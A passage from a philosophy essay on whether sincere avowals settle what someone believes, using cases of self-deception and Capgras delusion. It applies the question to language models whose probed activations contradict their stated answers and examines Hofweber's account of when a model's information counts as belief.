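The claim is easier to accept for intentions than for beliefs. If Nadia weighs up her evening and concludes "I intend to leave at six", she plausibly had no such intention until then. In the war example, it is harder to see when saying "I believe" could create the belief. Once she has considered the armies and alliances and been persuaded, she seems already to have judged that there will be a war, and adding "I believe" would only express that judgment. Coliva can say that people sometimes conclude "there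 will be a war" and sometimes "I believe there will be a war", but it isn't clear how anyone could tell which had happened.

### Evidence, expression and constitution

There are therefore at least three things one might mean by saying that avowals reveal beliefs.

One might mean that avowals are evidence. Nadia's avowal gives the pollster a reason to think that she expects a war, and the pollster should weigh it against whatever else is known about her. Empiricists about self-knowledge need to claim no more than this. They think that people know their own beliefs through introspection, inference or some reliable inner mechanism, so they hold that Nadia is well placed to report her beliefs but can be mistaken about them. Gertler defends this position in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*.

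Or one might mean that avowals express beliefs. Giving her view about the war is part of Nadia's holding it, and nobody else can give it for her, so she isn't a witness to it. This is Moran's position, and it allows for error, since he denies that people are infallible about their own minds. Hieronymi's account fits it well, although that account is meant to explain why people are responsible for their beliefs and includes no theory of avowals.

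The strongest claim is that avowals constitute beliefs, so a sincere avowal is true by its nature. Coliva holds this for the commitments that people create by ascribing them to themselves. Bilgrami holds it for all beliefs that are commitments, by which he means that a sincere avowal depends on the same readiness as the commitment itself.

An avowal that expresses a belief is normally also evidence of it, so Moran can accept what the empiricist says about evidence and add to it. The two views differ when an avowal conflicts with other evidence. Suppose the model answers "yes" when someone asks whether Sting is a police officer. If the answer is only evidence, we should weigh it against the probe's result and the rest of the model's behavior. If it expresses a belief, it has a special standing, but only if the model has a stand to express. If sincere avowals constitute commitments, and if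 the model can make one, its "yes" settles that it is committed to Sting's being a police officer, though it could still have a contrary belief as well.

### Whether making up one's mind is a way of knowing it

Both of Gertler's papers begin with a worry about any account that explains self-knowledge through agency. Knowing something usually means that it affects you. Gertler knows that her dog is coming because she hears leaves crackling under his paws. Exercising agency usually means that you affect the thing instead, as when she calls the dog and he comes. So when Moran says that Nadia makes up her mind about the war, he seems to explain how she shapes her beliefs, when the question was how she knows them.

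Gertler doesn't think this worry is decisive, because agentialists have something to say about knowledge. Moran argues that nobody can deliberate without assuming that her thinking about p determines what she believes about p. If Nadia thought her conclusions had no effect on her beliefs, it would be hard to see why she was weighing the evidence. As a rational thinker, she has a right to make this assumption, which in turn gives her a right to answer questions about her beliefs by considering the world. Burge argues similarly from people's obligations. We ought to revise our beliefs when the evidence is against them, and we couldn't do that unless we were entitled to rely on our judgments about what we believe.

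But someone can have a right to assume something false. Gertler develops an example of Burge's into a story about two jurors who believe that the defendant is guilty and then come to see that the evidence is weak. One immediately stops believing that the defendant is guilty. The other finds that he still thinks of the defendant as guilty, and he gets rid of the belief only by repeatedly imagining the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime.

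Suppose someone asks both jurors what they believe just after they have reviewed the evidence. If they answer by considering the case, in line with transparency, both will say they don't believe the defendant is guilty. For the stubborn juror, this is false. Moran has a reply. He says that a person who has to work on his own attitudes by indirect means can't speak about them with first-person authority, because he has to wait and see whether those means succeed. That seems right, but it means that the authority of an avowal depends on whether the speaker's conclusions govern what he thinks. Whether they do is an ordinary matter of fact about him, and he could be wrong about it even if he has a right to assume they do.

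Bilgrami could say that the stubborn juror has given up his commitment to the defendant's guilt and is left with a disposition. Then his avowal is correct, if we take it to be about his commitments. Someone deciding whether to let him vote on the verdict would still want to know about the disposition.

Gertler argues that we can explain the jurors' self-knowledge without any special rights once we see how they differ. Both might have learned of their original belief in the same way, say by picturing the defendant and noticing that he seemed guilty. They differ in that the better juror's reasons act directly on her beliefs, so she can safely infer from the weakness of the evidence that she no longer believes he is guilty. An empiricist would call this a reliable inference. Gertler concludes that empiricism survives the agentialists' challenge, but grants that agentialism may still be true.

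The empiricist explanation also accounts better for bias. In Gertler's example, Roy's daughter asks him for a loan to open a restaurant. He knows that most restaurants close within a year, but he loves her and wants her to succeed, so he dwells on her cooking, forgets that she has no business experience, and decides that the restaurant will probably do well. If somebody asks what he believes, he can look at what he takes to be the evidence and report his belief correctly. But his report is correct because his belief has shaped his view of the evidence, which is the reverse of what Moran describes. So avowals can be reliable in people who aren't reasoning well, for reasons that have little to do with rational agency.

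I think all this matters less for the question of what someone believes than for the theory of self-knowledge. If Nadia's conclusion about the war makes up her mind, then her avowal is true, whether or not she counts as knowing it in the way that Gertler knows about her dog. Still, an avowal settles what someone believes only if the thinking that produced it also controls what she goes on to infer and do. Most people meet this condition most of the time, which is why we trust them, but we have to check whether a new kind of speaker meets it.

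### Beliefs formed long ago

People have usually made up their minds before someone asks what they believe. Suppose the pollster next asks Nadia whether she believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which she learned at school. If she answers by making up her mind, she seems to form a new belief, and it is unclear why her avowal should reveal the one she has had for twenty years.

Gertler explains why agentialists are wary of people consulting their memory to find out what they believe. If I find out what I think about democracy by remembering what I have said about it, I treat my opinion as something inert that I have come across, and anyone else who remembered my remarks could do the same. I am then only attributing an opinion to myself, which doesn't commit me to anything.

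The agentialist can reply that people can consult their memory in two ways. Nadia could remember that she used to *believe* that Canberra was the capital, perhaps by picturing herself writing it in a test. More likely, she just remembers that Canberra *is* the capital. In that case her attention is on Australia throughout, so she has answered transparently. She has also relied on her old belief rather than replaced it, since her answer comes from what she learned at school.

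This reply fits what Moran and Hieronymi say. Moran claims only that people's beliefs have to be open to the question whether they are true, not that people usually arrive at them by deliberating. On Hieronymi's account, Nadia may have settled the question decades ago, and "There is a reason, but I can't remember it" can be an adequate answer when someone asks why she believes it.

The reply works less well when being asked changes someone's mind. Nadia has assumed for years that her neighbor is honest. When the pollster asks, she thinks about him carefully for the first time in years, remembers a missing parcel and a strange story about a ladder, and says that she doesn't believe he is honest. Her answer is true now, but it was false when the pollster began the question. Her avowal settles what she believes from this point on, but we need other evidence, including her memory, to find out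 what she believed that morning. Coliva accepts this limit and says that people know their past commitments from memory.

People also have beliefs they have never had occasion to avow. Moran's example is the belief that one's car is not edible. A person presumably has this belief before anyone brings it up, so her avowal can't have created it. Moran thinks such tacit beliefs need a different treatment from those people have put into words.

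### Whether Bilgrami defines error away

The most serious worry about (A) is that it may be true only because of how Bilgrami uses the word "sincere". If an avowal counts as sincere only if the speaker has the commitment, then no sincere avowal of a commitment is false.

Suppose Paul tells a pollster that he believes God answers prayers. He isn't lying or joking. His sister points out that he never prays, and didn't even when his son was in hospital. Paul agrees, and doesn't see why it should bother him. It seems natural to say that Paul spoke sincerely but was wrong about what he believed, whereas Bilgrami has to say that he didn't speak sincerely.

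Bilgrami anticipates something like this and asks what else could establish that an avowal is sincere. One candidate is that the speaker doesn't mean to deceive anyone. But Robin met that condition when she read the worksheet aloud, even though she wasn't telling anyone what she thought. Perhaps Paul was likewise just repeating a phrase he grew up with. If he had taken himself to believe that God answers prayers, he should at least have felt that his sister had a point. So it isn't arbitrary to require that a sincere speaker be open to criticism.

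The requirement that a committed person be ready to try to do better is harder to defend. Suppose Paul had said "Yes, that's inconsistent of me, and I'm too lazy to do anything about it." He understands and accepts the criticism, so he doesn't seem to be merely repeating a phrase. Yet he fails half of Bilgrami's condition for being committed, so his avowal has to be insincere. Here the definition does seem to be protecting the conclusion from a counterexample. Bilgrami's argument would still work without the requirement to try, but then it would take much less to be committed to something.

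Gertler makes a related point about beliefs that operate outside a person's awareness and conflict with what the person would avow, as many racist beliefs do. If these don't count as commitments, (A) doesn't apply to them. (A) then covers mainly the conscious beliefs that people would readily endorse, and few philosophers doubt that people know they have those beliefs.

Bilgrami can fairly reply that he has still made a substantive claim about what counts as evidence. If he is right, Paul's failure to pray isn't enough to refute Paul, and we have to see how Paul responds when someone points the failure out. This seems right for commitments.

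Even if we accept (A), we still have to look for that evidence. Accepting (A) only changes the sister's question from whether Paul's sincere avowal is true to whether his avowal is sincere. She would answer either question in the same way, by watching what he does when she criticizes him. Paul is no better off, because he may think he is being sincere when he isn't.

This matters for the model that says Sting is a police officer. We called its answer sincere because it was a straight answer, not meant to deceive. A speaker can give a straight answer without being ready to accept criticism or do better, so (A) doesn't guarantee that an answer sincere in this sense is true. We could adopt Bilgrami's stricter sense and check whether the model has this readiness. But if it does, that readiness already shows that it is committed, and we would have learned this from how it handles criticism, not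 from its "yes".

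## What to call the hidden state that contradicts an avowal

If Bilgrami is right, a woman who sincerely says her health is fine believes it, however anxiously she behaves. But something must explain her anxious behavior, and philosophers disagree about whether to call that a belief too.

Bilgrami doesn't say what the woman does, so let's add some details to his example. Helen tells everyone that her health is fine, and she isn't lying. But since the spring she has turned down every trip that would take her far from a hospital, giving a different excuse each time. She has also rewritten her will, and she changes the subject when anyone mentions medical tests. Her friends can see the pattern, but Helen hasn't noticed it.

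One could say any of four things about her:

1. Her avowal is false, because what she really believes is that she is sick.
2. She believes that her health is fine, and she also believes, without knowing it, that she is or might be sick.
3. She is committed to her health's being fine, and she has a contrary belief of a different kind, which is a disposition.
4. She believes only that her health is fine. She also carries the information that she is sick, which affects what she does but isn't a belief.

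Bilgrami gives the second answer and Coliva the third. On the assertion view, the fourth applies to a model whose activations contradict its stated answer.

### Whether Helen is wrong about what she believes

Bilgrami admits it would be simpler to call Helen's avowal false, but he thinks her behavior is the wrong evidence. As with Nadia's flat beside the naval base, the test is how she responds when someone points out the pattern. If she says "How silly, there's nothing wrong with me" and books a trip, she meets his condition for being committed, and her avowal was true.

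But she might say, "I suppose I've believed I was ill since March." Bilgrami could say that she was committed to her good health until that moment and then changed her mind. This seems unlikely, because learning that she avoids trips gives her no reason to change her mind about her health unless she realizes that she has been reacting to a symptom. It is more natural to think that she is correcting a mistake about herself. Bilgrami would then have to say that her earlier avowal wasn't sincere, a reply that looked suspicious in Paul's case.

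But suppose Helen gives the first reply, and so really is committed to the belief that she is healthy. Attributing a contrary belief to her as well may violate the principle of charity, which philosophers usually accept and which tells interpreters not to attribute blatantly inconsistent beliefs to people. Bilgrami replies that an inconsistency isn't blatant if something explains it. Helen's is explained by her not knowing about one of her beliefs, perhaps because the thought of being sick upsets her, or because she is busy and doesn't want to deal with it. In other cases, someone knows about both beliefs but has never considered them together.

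Bilgrami's account also implies that the hidden belief must be a disposition. He thinks people always know their own commitments, because nobody can try to live up to a commitment she doesn't know she has. Helen doesn't know she believes that she is sick, so that belief can't be a commitment. Coliva, who says she is following Bilgrami's lead, gives almost the same answer. They differ mainly about the word "belief", which Bilgrami thinks is ambiguous, while Coliva thinks commitments and dispositions are both beliefs in a single broad sense.

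Bilgrami thinks Helen isn't answerable for what her hidden belief makes her do. Suppose one of the trips was for a friend's fiftieth birthday, and the friend resents her for missing it. Bilgrami thinks this resentment would be unjustified, because people can justifiably resent only what comes from states the other person knows about. Krista Lawlor, reviewing his book, objected that when a self-deceived person hurts someone out of spite, we blame her for the spite as well as for not seeing the harm. Bilgrami agrees that we often react this way but denies that we are justified.

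If he is right, the hidden belief is closer to mere information than the word "belief" suggests. But he still has a reason to call it a belief, since beliefs as dispositions, on his account, combine with desires to cause behavior that fits their content. Helen, for example, wants to be near help if she collapses, and staying close to a hospital makes sense if she is sick.

Moran also counts suppressed beliefs as beliefs. He describes someone who has never put into words that her brother is her parents' favorite, although her feelings and behavior show that she believes it. This belief may conflict with what she would avow, and Moran remarks that the avowed belief may be the one that needs correcting. So Bilgrami, Coliva and Moran would all reject the claim that Helen has only one belief and some information that contradicts it.

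### Jane and her husband

McGlynn's *Suspicious Minds* (2019) quotes an example from Coliva that shows what we gain by counting both states as beliefs. Jane tells her friends that her husband, Jim, is completely trustworthy. But she searches his pockets before doing the laundry and lingers over his incoming messages when she dusts his laptop. A psychoanalyst friend tells her about Freud's theories, and Jane realizes with shame what she has been doing. She still knows that Jim is the most truthful of men, so she thinks, "I do believe that Jim is unfaithful to me, but he is not."

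This has the form of Moore's paradox, but Coliva thinks it is legitimate. Like the sentence Ben could have said about his clock, it reports a disposition and then expresses a commitment.

Because Coliva recognizes two kinds of belief, she can explain why Jane's thought makes sense even though "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't" is normally absurd. If all beliefs were dispositions, "I believe" would only report a tendency, and adding that the tendency was mistaken would not be absurd. If all beliefs were commitments, Jane would need another word for what she had found out. She could say that she carries the information that Jim is unfaithful, but this is awkward, partly because we don't usually call something information if we think it's false. It also makes her shame harder to understand, since she is ashamed of having suspected him.

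Coliva also tries to explain what is wrong with the ordinary, absurd cases. She first suggests that someone committed to p ought to use p as a premise in her reasoning, so anyone who thought "I believe that p, but not-p" would be bound to reason from contradictory premises. Coliva decides this is too weak, because if an irrational person could have both commitments, the thought might simply describe her correctly. So she argues that nobody can knowingly have both, because they would require incompatible actions. If Jane wants to stay dry, a commitment to the claim that it is raining binds her to open her umbrella, and a commitment to the claim that it is not raining binds her to keep it closed.

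McGlynn doubts that a belief binds anyone to a particular action like this, since what Jane ought to do with her umbrella depends on her other beliefs and desires. He is also surprised by the claim that contradictory commitments are impossible rather than just deeply irrational. His own explanation relies on the principle that anyone who believes a conjunction also believes each half of it, and it doesn't mention commitments.

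1. Suppose someone believes "I believe that p, but not-p".
2. Then she believes not-p, because that is one of the halves.
3. What she believes is true only if the other half is true as well, so it is true only if she also believes p.
4. So it can be true only if she has contradictory beliefs, and a little reflection would show her this.

He thinks Jane's thought is still somewhat absurd, although the long story makes it less so. He compares it with "I did believe that Jim is unfaithful to me, but he is not", which sounds fine.

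McGlynn's explanation is simpler, and it weakens the claim that only a theory with two kinds of belief can make sense of Moore's paradox. But it doesn't count against the claim that Jane has two beliefs. By his own reasoning, her thought is true only if she believes both that Jim is unfaithful and that he isn't, and Coliva says that she does believe both. The thought may still sound odd to McGlynn just because Jane is admitting to an inconsistency she hasn't yet resolved.

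### Whether commitments and dispositions are both beliefs

McGlynn also asks why commitments and dispositions should count as two kinds of belief. The word "belief" might be like "jade", which names two different minerals, as Georges Rey thinks. Or perhaps only the commitments are beliefs, and the dispositions are what Tamar Gendler calls aliefs. These are automatic responses, such as a tourist's trembling on a glass walkway that she knows is safe.

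Coliva replies that the two have enough in common to be like "two species of the same genus". Someone committed to p has at least some of the dispositions of someone with the dispositional belief that p. Helen, for example, is committed to the claim that she is healthy, and this shows in how she answers questions about her health and perhaps in her plans for retirement.

As McGlynn points out, Coliva says little more than this about the overlap. Her remarks could even help her opponents. If commitments and dispositional beliefs share certain dispositions, a dispositionalist can say that those dispositions make both of them beliefs, and that a commitment is a belief with something added.

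The comparison with jade also doesn't show that Helen's hidden state is mere information. Jadeite and nephrite are equally good examples of jade, so if belief is like jade, Helen has one belief of each sort. To conclude that she has only one belief, we would need a reason to apply the word "belief" only to commitments. The comparison with aliefs might provide one, but Helen's behavior isn't much like trembling on a walkway, because she has to keep track of where the hospitals are and invent a plausible excuse each time.

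Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* discusses a more general reason for favoring what people say. Intellectualists hold that when people's behavior conflicts with their words, they believe what they say. One motivation is the idea that beliefs are intelligent states, and only states involved in language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to qualify. Marley-Payne rejects intellectualism. Helen's case suggests one problem with this motivation, since her hidden state guides some fairly sophisticated planning.

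On Schwitzgebel's account, Ana only partly believes that her clock is fast, and he would probably refuse to choose among the four answers here. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he borrows Gilbert Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. Such a person will readily say so, agree with others who say so and object to those who deny it, among other things. Helen has some of the dispositions of someone who believes she is sick and some of someone who believes she is well. On this approach, the most accurate answer may just be a list of her dispositions.

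### What would make the hidden state mere information

Someone who thinks that Helen has only one belief needs a criterion that excludes her hidden state without excluding too many ordinary beliefs.

One possible criterion is self-knowledge. In *Replies to Leite, Shaw, and Campbell*, Marcus defends an argument that the state we typically attribute to normal adults with the word "belief" is inseparable from their knowledge that they have it. The idea is that a belief is part of a person's own take on the world. Helen doesn't know about her hidden state, so it wouldn't be a belief in this sense. But Marcus's claim is about what we typically attribute, which leaves room for a less typical sense of "belief" that applies to her.

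Gareth Evans suggested another criterion. In *The Varieties of Reference*, he reserved "belief" for a sophisticated state connected with judgment and therefore with reasons. He used "information" for what people receive through perception, testimony and memory. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. On Evans's view, that person is in a state with the content that the lines are unequal, but doesn't believe that they are. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, explains that receiving information from an object isn't enough even for thinking about it. For example, a person might be unable to use the information to locate the object.

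Under Evans's criterion, whether Helen's state is a belief depends on how it arose. Suppose she found a lump in March, concluded that she was ill and then pushed the thought away. Her state would then have come from a judgment she made for a reason, so it would plausibly be a belief. But if she never judged that she was ill, and only has a vague sense from growing up with a sick mother that she would be next, then her state is probably just information.

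This second result is less convincing if the state still responds to reasons. Suppose a routine checkup goes well and Helen starts accepting invitations again, without noticing that anything has changed. Her hidden state has responded to evidence about her health, as a belief should. The lines in the illusion, by contrast, still look unequal however often someone measures them.

Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) draws the line in more detail. He called psychological states subdoxastic if they help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. One example comes from Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed people two copies of a pattern of random dots, one to each eye, with a section of one copy shifted sideways. People saw that section in front of or behind the rest. Some mechanism must have measured the shift, but they couldn't say anything about it and just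 believed that some dots looked closer.

Stich thinks subdoxastic states differ from beliefs in two ways. First, people normally have access to their beliefs. A cooperative adult who believes that p will generally say so when asked. Second, beliefs are inferentially integrated, so almost any belief can combine with others to produce new ones. A measurement in the visual system, which is a subdoxastic state, helps produce one sort of belief and is otherwise isolated.

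Stich illustrates the importance of integration with an experiment by Hess. Men found a portrait more attractive when the pupils were enlarged, but they generally couldn't say what was different. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked, so the information wasn't completely inaccessible. Stich thinks we are still reluctant to say the men already believed the pupils were larger, and he attributes this to the information's isolation from their beliefs.

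Helen's state seems to fail the test of access, because she says no when asked whether she is sick. But Stich makes an exception for unconscious beliefs of the kind psychoanalysts describe. He says we might still count a state as a belief if some mechanism is actively blocking access to it. If Helen's fear prevents her from admitting that she thinks she is sick, the exception covers her state.

Her state also seems integrated. When a friend suggests a cottage in the hills, Helen's belief that the nearest hospital is two hours away leads her to decline. If she then hears that a clinic has opened in the village and changes her answer, her hidden state has combined with something she has just learned. By Stich's criteria, this is good evidence that it is a belief. If instead her heart raced when she passed a hospital but she accepted every invitation, it would be much more plausible to call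 her state mere information.

A post on the Brains Blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, tests Stich's idea by separating access from integration. Suppose you have access to a principle of grammar and are disposed to judge it true. You also believe that if it is true, Noam Chomsky is mistaken, but you are not disposed to conclude that he is. It seems fair to criticize you for this, whereas nobody would criticize you for failing to draw conclusions from a measurement in your visual system. This suggests that you believe the principle even though it is isolated, and that access therefore matters more than integration.

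If access is what matters, the answer depends on whether Stich was right to make an exception for blocked access. There is good reason to think he was. When one of Hess's subjects looks again and notices the pupils, we naturally say he has formed a new belief. But when Helen finally admits that she has thought she was ill since March, she seems to be describing a belief she already had. A defender of the mere-information answer would have to say that she is wrong, and that her belief began when she admitted it.

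Pointing out that something in Helen's brain is processing information also doesn't settle whether she believes she is sick. In reply to a critic who doubts that suppressed beliefs could be components of an information-processing system, Moran says that such a system, if we have one, is meant to explain how people believe and learn things, and doesn't show that they don't. Nerves and muscles make it possible for a person to kick a ball, but they don't kick it themselves. Likewise, Helen's brain might store and use the content that she is sick, and this might be how she believes it. Calling a pattern of activations in a language model "information" doesn't settle whether the model has a belief either.

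### Whether people go by words or by actions

The way people ordinarily talk about belief, which three philosophers studied in experiments, might also support the claim that Helen believes only what she says.

Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, told people about Don, who says after a brain injury in a car accident that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. This delusion is known as Capgras syndrome, and people who have it often go on living with the supposed impostor as before. In the first experiment, 121 people read either that Don still ate meals and shared a bed with Katherine or that he now refused to. In every group, at least 90% said that he believed, or at least on some level thought, that she was an impostor, and his behavior made no significant difference to their answers.

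In the second experiment, Don always treated Katherine as his wife, but he called her an impostor either once or every day. The 202 participants rated how far they agreed with one statement about him, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). These were the average ratings:

| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it every day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He believes she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
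| He thinks she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| He believes she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| He thinks she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

So people went by Don's words when he repeated himself every day, and by his actions when he spoke only once. When he spoke daily, they also tended to agree that he *thought* Katherine was an impostor and that he *thought* she was his wife, though different people rated the two statements.

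In a third experiment, 55 people therefore rated both statements. Among those asked what Don thinks, the average rating was 1.63 for "impostor" and 0.70 for "wife". Rose and colleagues conclude that the same people attribute contradictory attitudes to him. This is plausible, but the averages alone don't show how many people agreed with both statements.

Two further experiments tested other explanations. People might have chosen "believes" only for lack of a better word, so Rose and colleagues offered 137 participants "imagines" as an alternative. In one group, 63% still preferred "actually believes" to "imagines", and in another, 90% preferred "at least on some level thinks" to "is just imagining". In the last experiment, 120 people read about an office worker who tells his boss that the boss is a foreign spy. They were more likely to attribute the belief to him if he said this daily, whether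 he had a delusional disorder or just a passion for mystery novels.

If people treat Helen as they treat Don, they will say she believes her health is fine, since she keeps saying so. They may also say she thinks she is sick. That would fit Bilgrami's and Coliva's answers better than the claim that her avowal is false or that she has only one belief. But the experiments didn't include a case like hers, where someone is hiding something from herself.

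Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, propose two everyday categories of belief. Someone has a thin belief that p if she represents p as true and stores it as information. A thick belief requires something more, such as being glad that p, endorsing it emotionally, avowing it or acting to promote an agenda that makes sense if p is true. This distinction could explain why people might say that Don thinks Katherine is his wife but hesitate to say that he believes it.

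On this proposal, Helen's hidden state would be at least a thin belief, because storing something as information is enough for thin belief. The claim that she has only one belief would have to be about thick belief. But thick beliefs aren't the same as commitments. Helen's hidden state comes with fear and shapes her plans, and emotion and action can make a belief thick. So she might have two thick beliefs, even though she avows only one.

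Part of the evidence for the proposal is a story about Karen, a student whose parents taught her that the earth is at the center of the universe. She still accepts this, but she writes the correct answer in her physics exam. Buckwalter and colleagues divided 329 people into three groups. The first group was asked whether Karen believes that the earth revolves around the sun, and only 11% said yes. In the second group, whose story added that she later told friends she couldn't deny the evidence, 61% said yes. The third group read the original story but was asked whether "at least on some level" she *thinks* that the earth revolves around the sun, and 66% said yes. The pattern was similar but weaker for a border collie that barks the answers to sums (48%, 66% and 70%).

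The second figure for Karen is easy to explain without two categories, because her remark to her friends is new evidence of what she believes. Buckwalter and colleagues accept that this figure wouldn't prove much on its own, and they rely on the combination of results.

The changed question has a problem too, because "at least on some level" may make people readier to say yes to almost anything. In a follow-up with 64 people, Buckwalter and colleagues added the phrase to the question about knowledge as well, and 80% said that on some level Karen *knows* that the earth revolves around the sun. Without the phrase, 47% of the people who had the other thin-belief question said she knows it. If a higher figure for "think" is evidence of thin belief, a higher figure for "know" should be evidence of thin knowledge, which the researchers don't propose.

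They have a partial answer, because the phrase "on some level" doesn't make people agree to everything. In another experiment, a student called Sloan has never been to class and picks the right exam answer at random. Only 28% of those asked said that on some level he thinks it is right, compared with 23% who said he believes it. So people seem to need some sign that a person has taken in the information before they will say he thinks it, even on some level.

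Surveys like these can show how people use the word "belief", but they don't settle what belief is. People used to call whales fish, and a survey of their usage wouldn't have settled how to classify whales. Rose and colleagues allow that a philosopher might argue that ordinary usage is wrong, or that a scientist might study delusions without relying on it. They tend to count a large departure from ordinary usage against a theory, but not necessarily decisively.

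The surveys could matter more if belief is a commitment in Brandom's sense, because such commitments are statuses that people give one another. But the participants answered questions about what Don believes and thinks, and we can't tell from their answers what they would hold him to. Researchers studying commitment might ask participants whether he owes Katherine an explanation for calling her an impostor and then sitting down to dinner with her.

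## The argument that a model believes what it asserts

Bilgrami and Coliva would both say that Helen has two beliefs about her health. On the assertion view, a model that says Sting is a police officer while its activations carry the opposite has only one belief about him. Anyone who wants to get from theories like theirs to that conclusion has to add some premises. Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print, so this version is a reconstruction:

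1. To believe p is to be committed to p.
2. Anyone who sincerely avows p is committed to p.
3. A language model's sincere answers are its avowals.
4. A representation that a model doesn't avow is not a commitment.
5. The model sincerely answers that Sting is a police officer. It also has a representation of the contrary, which it doesn't avow.
6. So the model is committed to Sting's being a police officer (from 2, 3 and 5), and therefore believes it (from 1).
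7. So the contrary representation is not a belief (from 1, 4 and 5). It is mere information.

Philosophers who ask whether AI systems have beliefs usually start from other theories. *AI Wellbeing*, for example, considers theories ranging from dispositionalism and interpretationism to representationalism, and finds that almost all of them allow language agents to have beliefs. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) does apply Brandom's theory to language models, but its conclusion is close to the opposite of step 6. On its account, a model's output can lead people to start keeping score, but the model keeps no score itself and isn't accountable to anyone.

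### What the theories of human belief supply

Premise 1 combines two claims, that every commitment is a belief and that every belief is a commitment. Step 6 depends on the first claim, and step 7 depends on the second. Bilgrami and Coliva accept only the first, and Tebben would reject both.

A defender could reply that she is using "belief" only to mean a commitment, and Bilgrami would let her do that. But then step 7 means only that the contrary representation isn't a belief in that sense. The model might still believe, in the dispositional sense, that Sting isn't a police officer, and the dispositional sense is the one that matters if we want to know whether the model will put him on a list of police officers.

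Premise 2 is well supported as a claim about people, but only if "sincere" has Bilgrami's strict sense. Premise 5 uses the looser sense, in which a straight answer is enough, and Paul's case showed that someone can be sincere in one sense but not the other. So if "sincere" has the same meaning throughout, either premise 2 loses Bilgrami's support or premise 5 needs evidence that the "yes" doesn't provide.

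If the defender drops sincerity and relies on Brandom, the argument implies that liars believe their lies. For Brandom, anyone who asserts something undertakes a commitment, even when lying. Combined with premise 1, this means that Robin would have believed what she told the caretaker about the gate.

Premise 3 is entirely new. Someone who grants that a machine can avow something must still find out when a model is speaking for itself. The blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing a believer. It suggests testing with false beliefs that the model would consider harmful, since the model may refuse to role-play those. The post calls this only a slight improvement, and such a test wouldn't help with a harmless claim about Sting.

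Premise 4 is too strong. Ana was committed to her clock being fast before she warned her first visitor, and people have many commitments they never put into words. The defender can instead claim only that a representation isn't a commitment if the model would deny its content when asked. This weaker premise still covers the running example, where someone did ask.

Philosophers disagree about whether representing something already involves a kind of commitment. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises this question with SmartCredit, an AI system that assesses credit risk. It supposes that one of SmartCredit's states has the content that Lucie is high risk, and asks what would make it true that SmartCredit is committed to that content. Scott Soames thinks we often represent things without committing ourselves, as when we imagine that something is red. Peter Hanks thinks commitment is built into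 predication, the act of attributing a property to something. *Making AI Intelligible* tentatively adopts Soames's view and then looks for what must be added to representation to get commitment.

If Hanks is right and the contrary representation predicates something of Sting, the model may have taken a stand against its own "yes". The defender could answer that this kind of commitment is less demanding than Bilgrami's, since it doesn't involve accepting criticism. That seems a fair reply, but then premise 4 depends on a demanding notion of commitment, and premise 3 has to use the same notion. If the "yes" counts as a commitment just because it puts a claim forward, the defender can't exclude the representation on the ground that nobody can hold the model to it.

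Step 7 also shows less than it seems to. Even if all five premises are true, the model might have contradictory beliefs, because the argument shows only that the contrary representation isn't one of its beliefs. Suppose the model said earlier in the conversation that all of Sting's jobs have been in music or teaching. For Brandom, it would then be committed to the claim that Sting isn't a police officer, just as Ana was committed to the claim that the plumber came at 2:50. By premise 1, the model would believe that Sting isn't a police officer, whatever its activations contain.

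### When information becomes belief

The philosopher Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors have come closest to working out the assertion view. They ask whether norms of rationality, such as consistency, apply to language models. Since these are norms for believers, they first have to ask whether models believe anything.

They begin by distinguishing carrying information from believing. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animal that made them, and a dictionary carries information about words, but neither the snow nor the dictionary believes anything. Similarly, a language model might contain a lot of information about the world without having any beliefs about it.

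Hofweber and his co-authors distinguish beliefs from other representations by their standard of correctness. A belief is correct only if it is true. When a model has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict a large body of text, its states are correct if they help it predict that text. Suppose the text includes a forum where fans joke that Sting is a police officer. A state that leads the model to predict more of these jokes is correct by this standard, even though the jokes are false.

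Further training can change the standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. If the raters reward truthfulness, the model's states can acquire the function of being true. A model might also acquire this function by receiving camera images, or by learning from text that its developers chose because it was true. Text that was true only by luck wouldn't be enough, because a state's function depends on what it is supposed to do. Hofweber and his co-authors conclude that pre-trained models generally don't have beliefs, but that models with the right further training might well.

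Hofweber and his co-authors acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. A rater who thought Sting was a police officer would reward the wrong answer. They don't try to settle exactly how close the connection to truth has to be, and they point out that human perception raises a similar problem.

The dictionary example raises a different worry. Truth is a standard of correctness for the entries, since editors check them for accuracy, but the dictionary doesn't believe anything. The proposal can exclude it by requiring that the states belong to a system whose behavior they help produce. Hofweber and his co-authors do assume, when they discuss consistency, that a model's representations are causally connected to its text in the right way.

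But the contrary representation may meet this condition too. If training for truthfulness gave the model's representations the function of being true, it may have given that function to the one the probe reads. If this representation also affects what the model writes, for instance by making "yes" somewhat less likely, there is a good case that it is a belief, even though the model said "yes". So this account of belief gives some support to the idea that models have beliefs, but it doesn't give special status to the ones they assert.

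It also requires less than a commitment in Bilgrami's sense. A state can have the function of being true even if the model accepts no criticism, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood without undertaking to do so. Hofweber and his co-authors even doubt that norms for *changing* one's beliefs apply to current models, partly because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. They regard a change of belief through fine-tuning as something developers do to the model, not as the model's response to reasons. That seems right about fine-tuning, but a model can also change its answer within a conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that the degrees of belief they inferred changed meaningfully as models reasoned about a case.

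### The Minimal Assent Connection

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and represent it as a number from 0 to 1. Language models also produce probabilities, but these are for which token comes next, and a token isn't something one can believe. Hofweber and his co-authors connect token probabilities to credences with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection, which measures a model's credence in p by how likely it is to answer yes when asked "Is it the case that p?"

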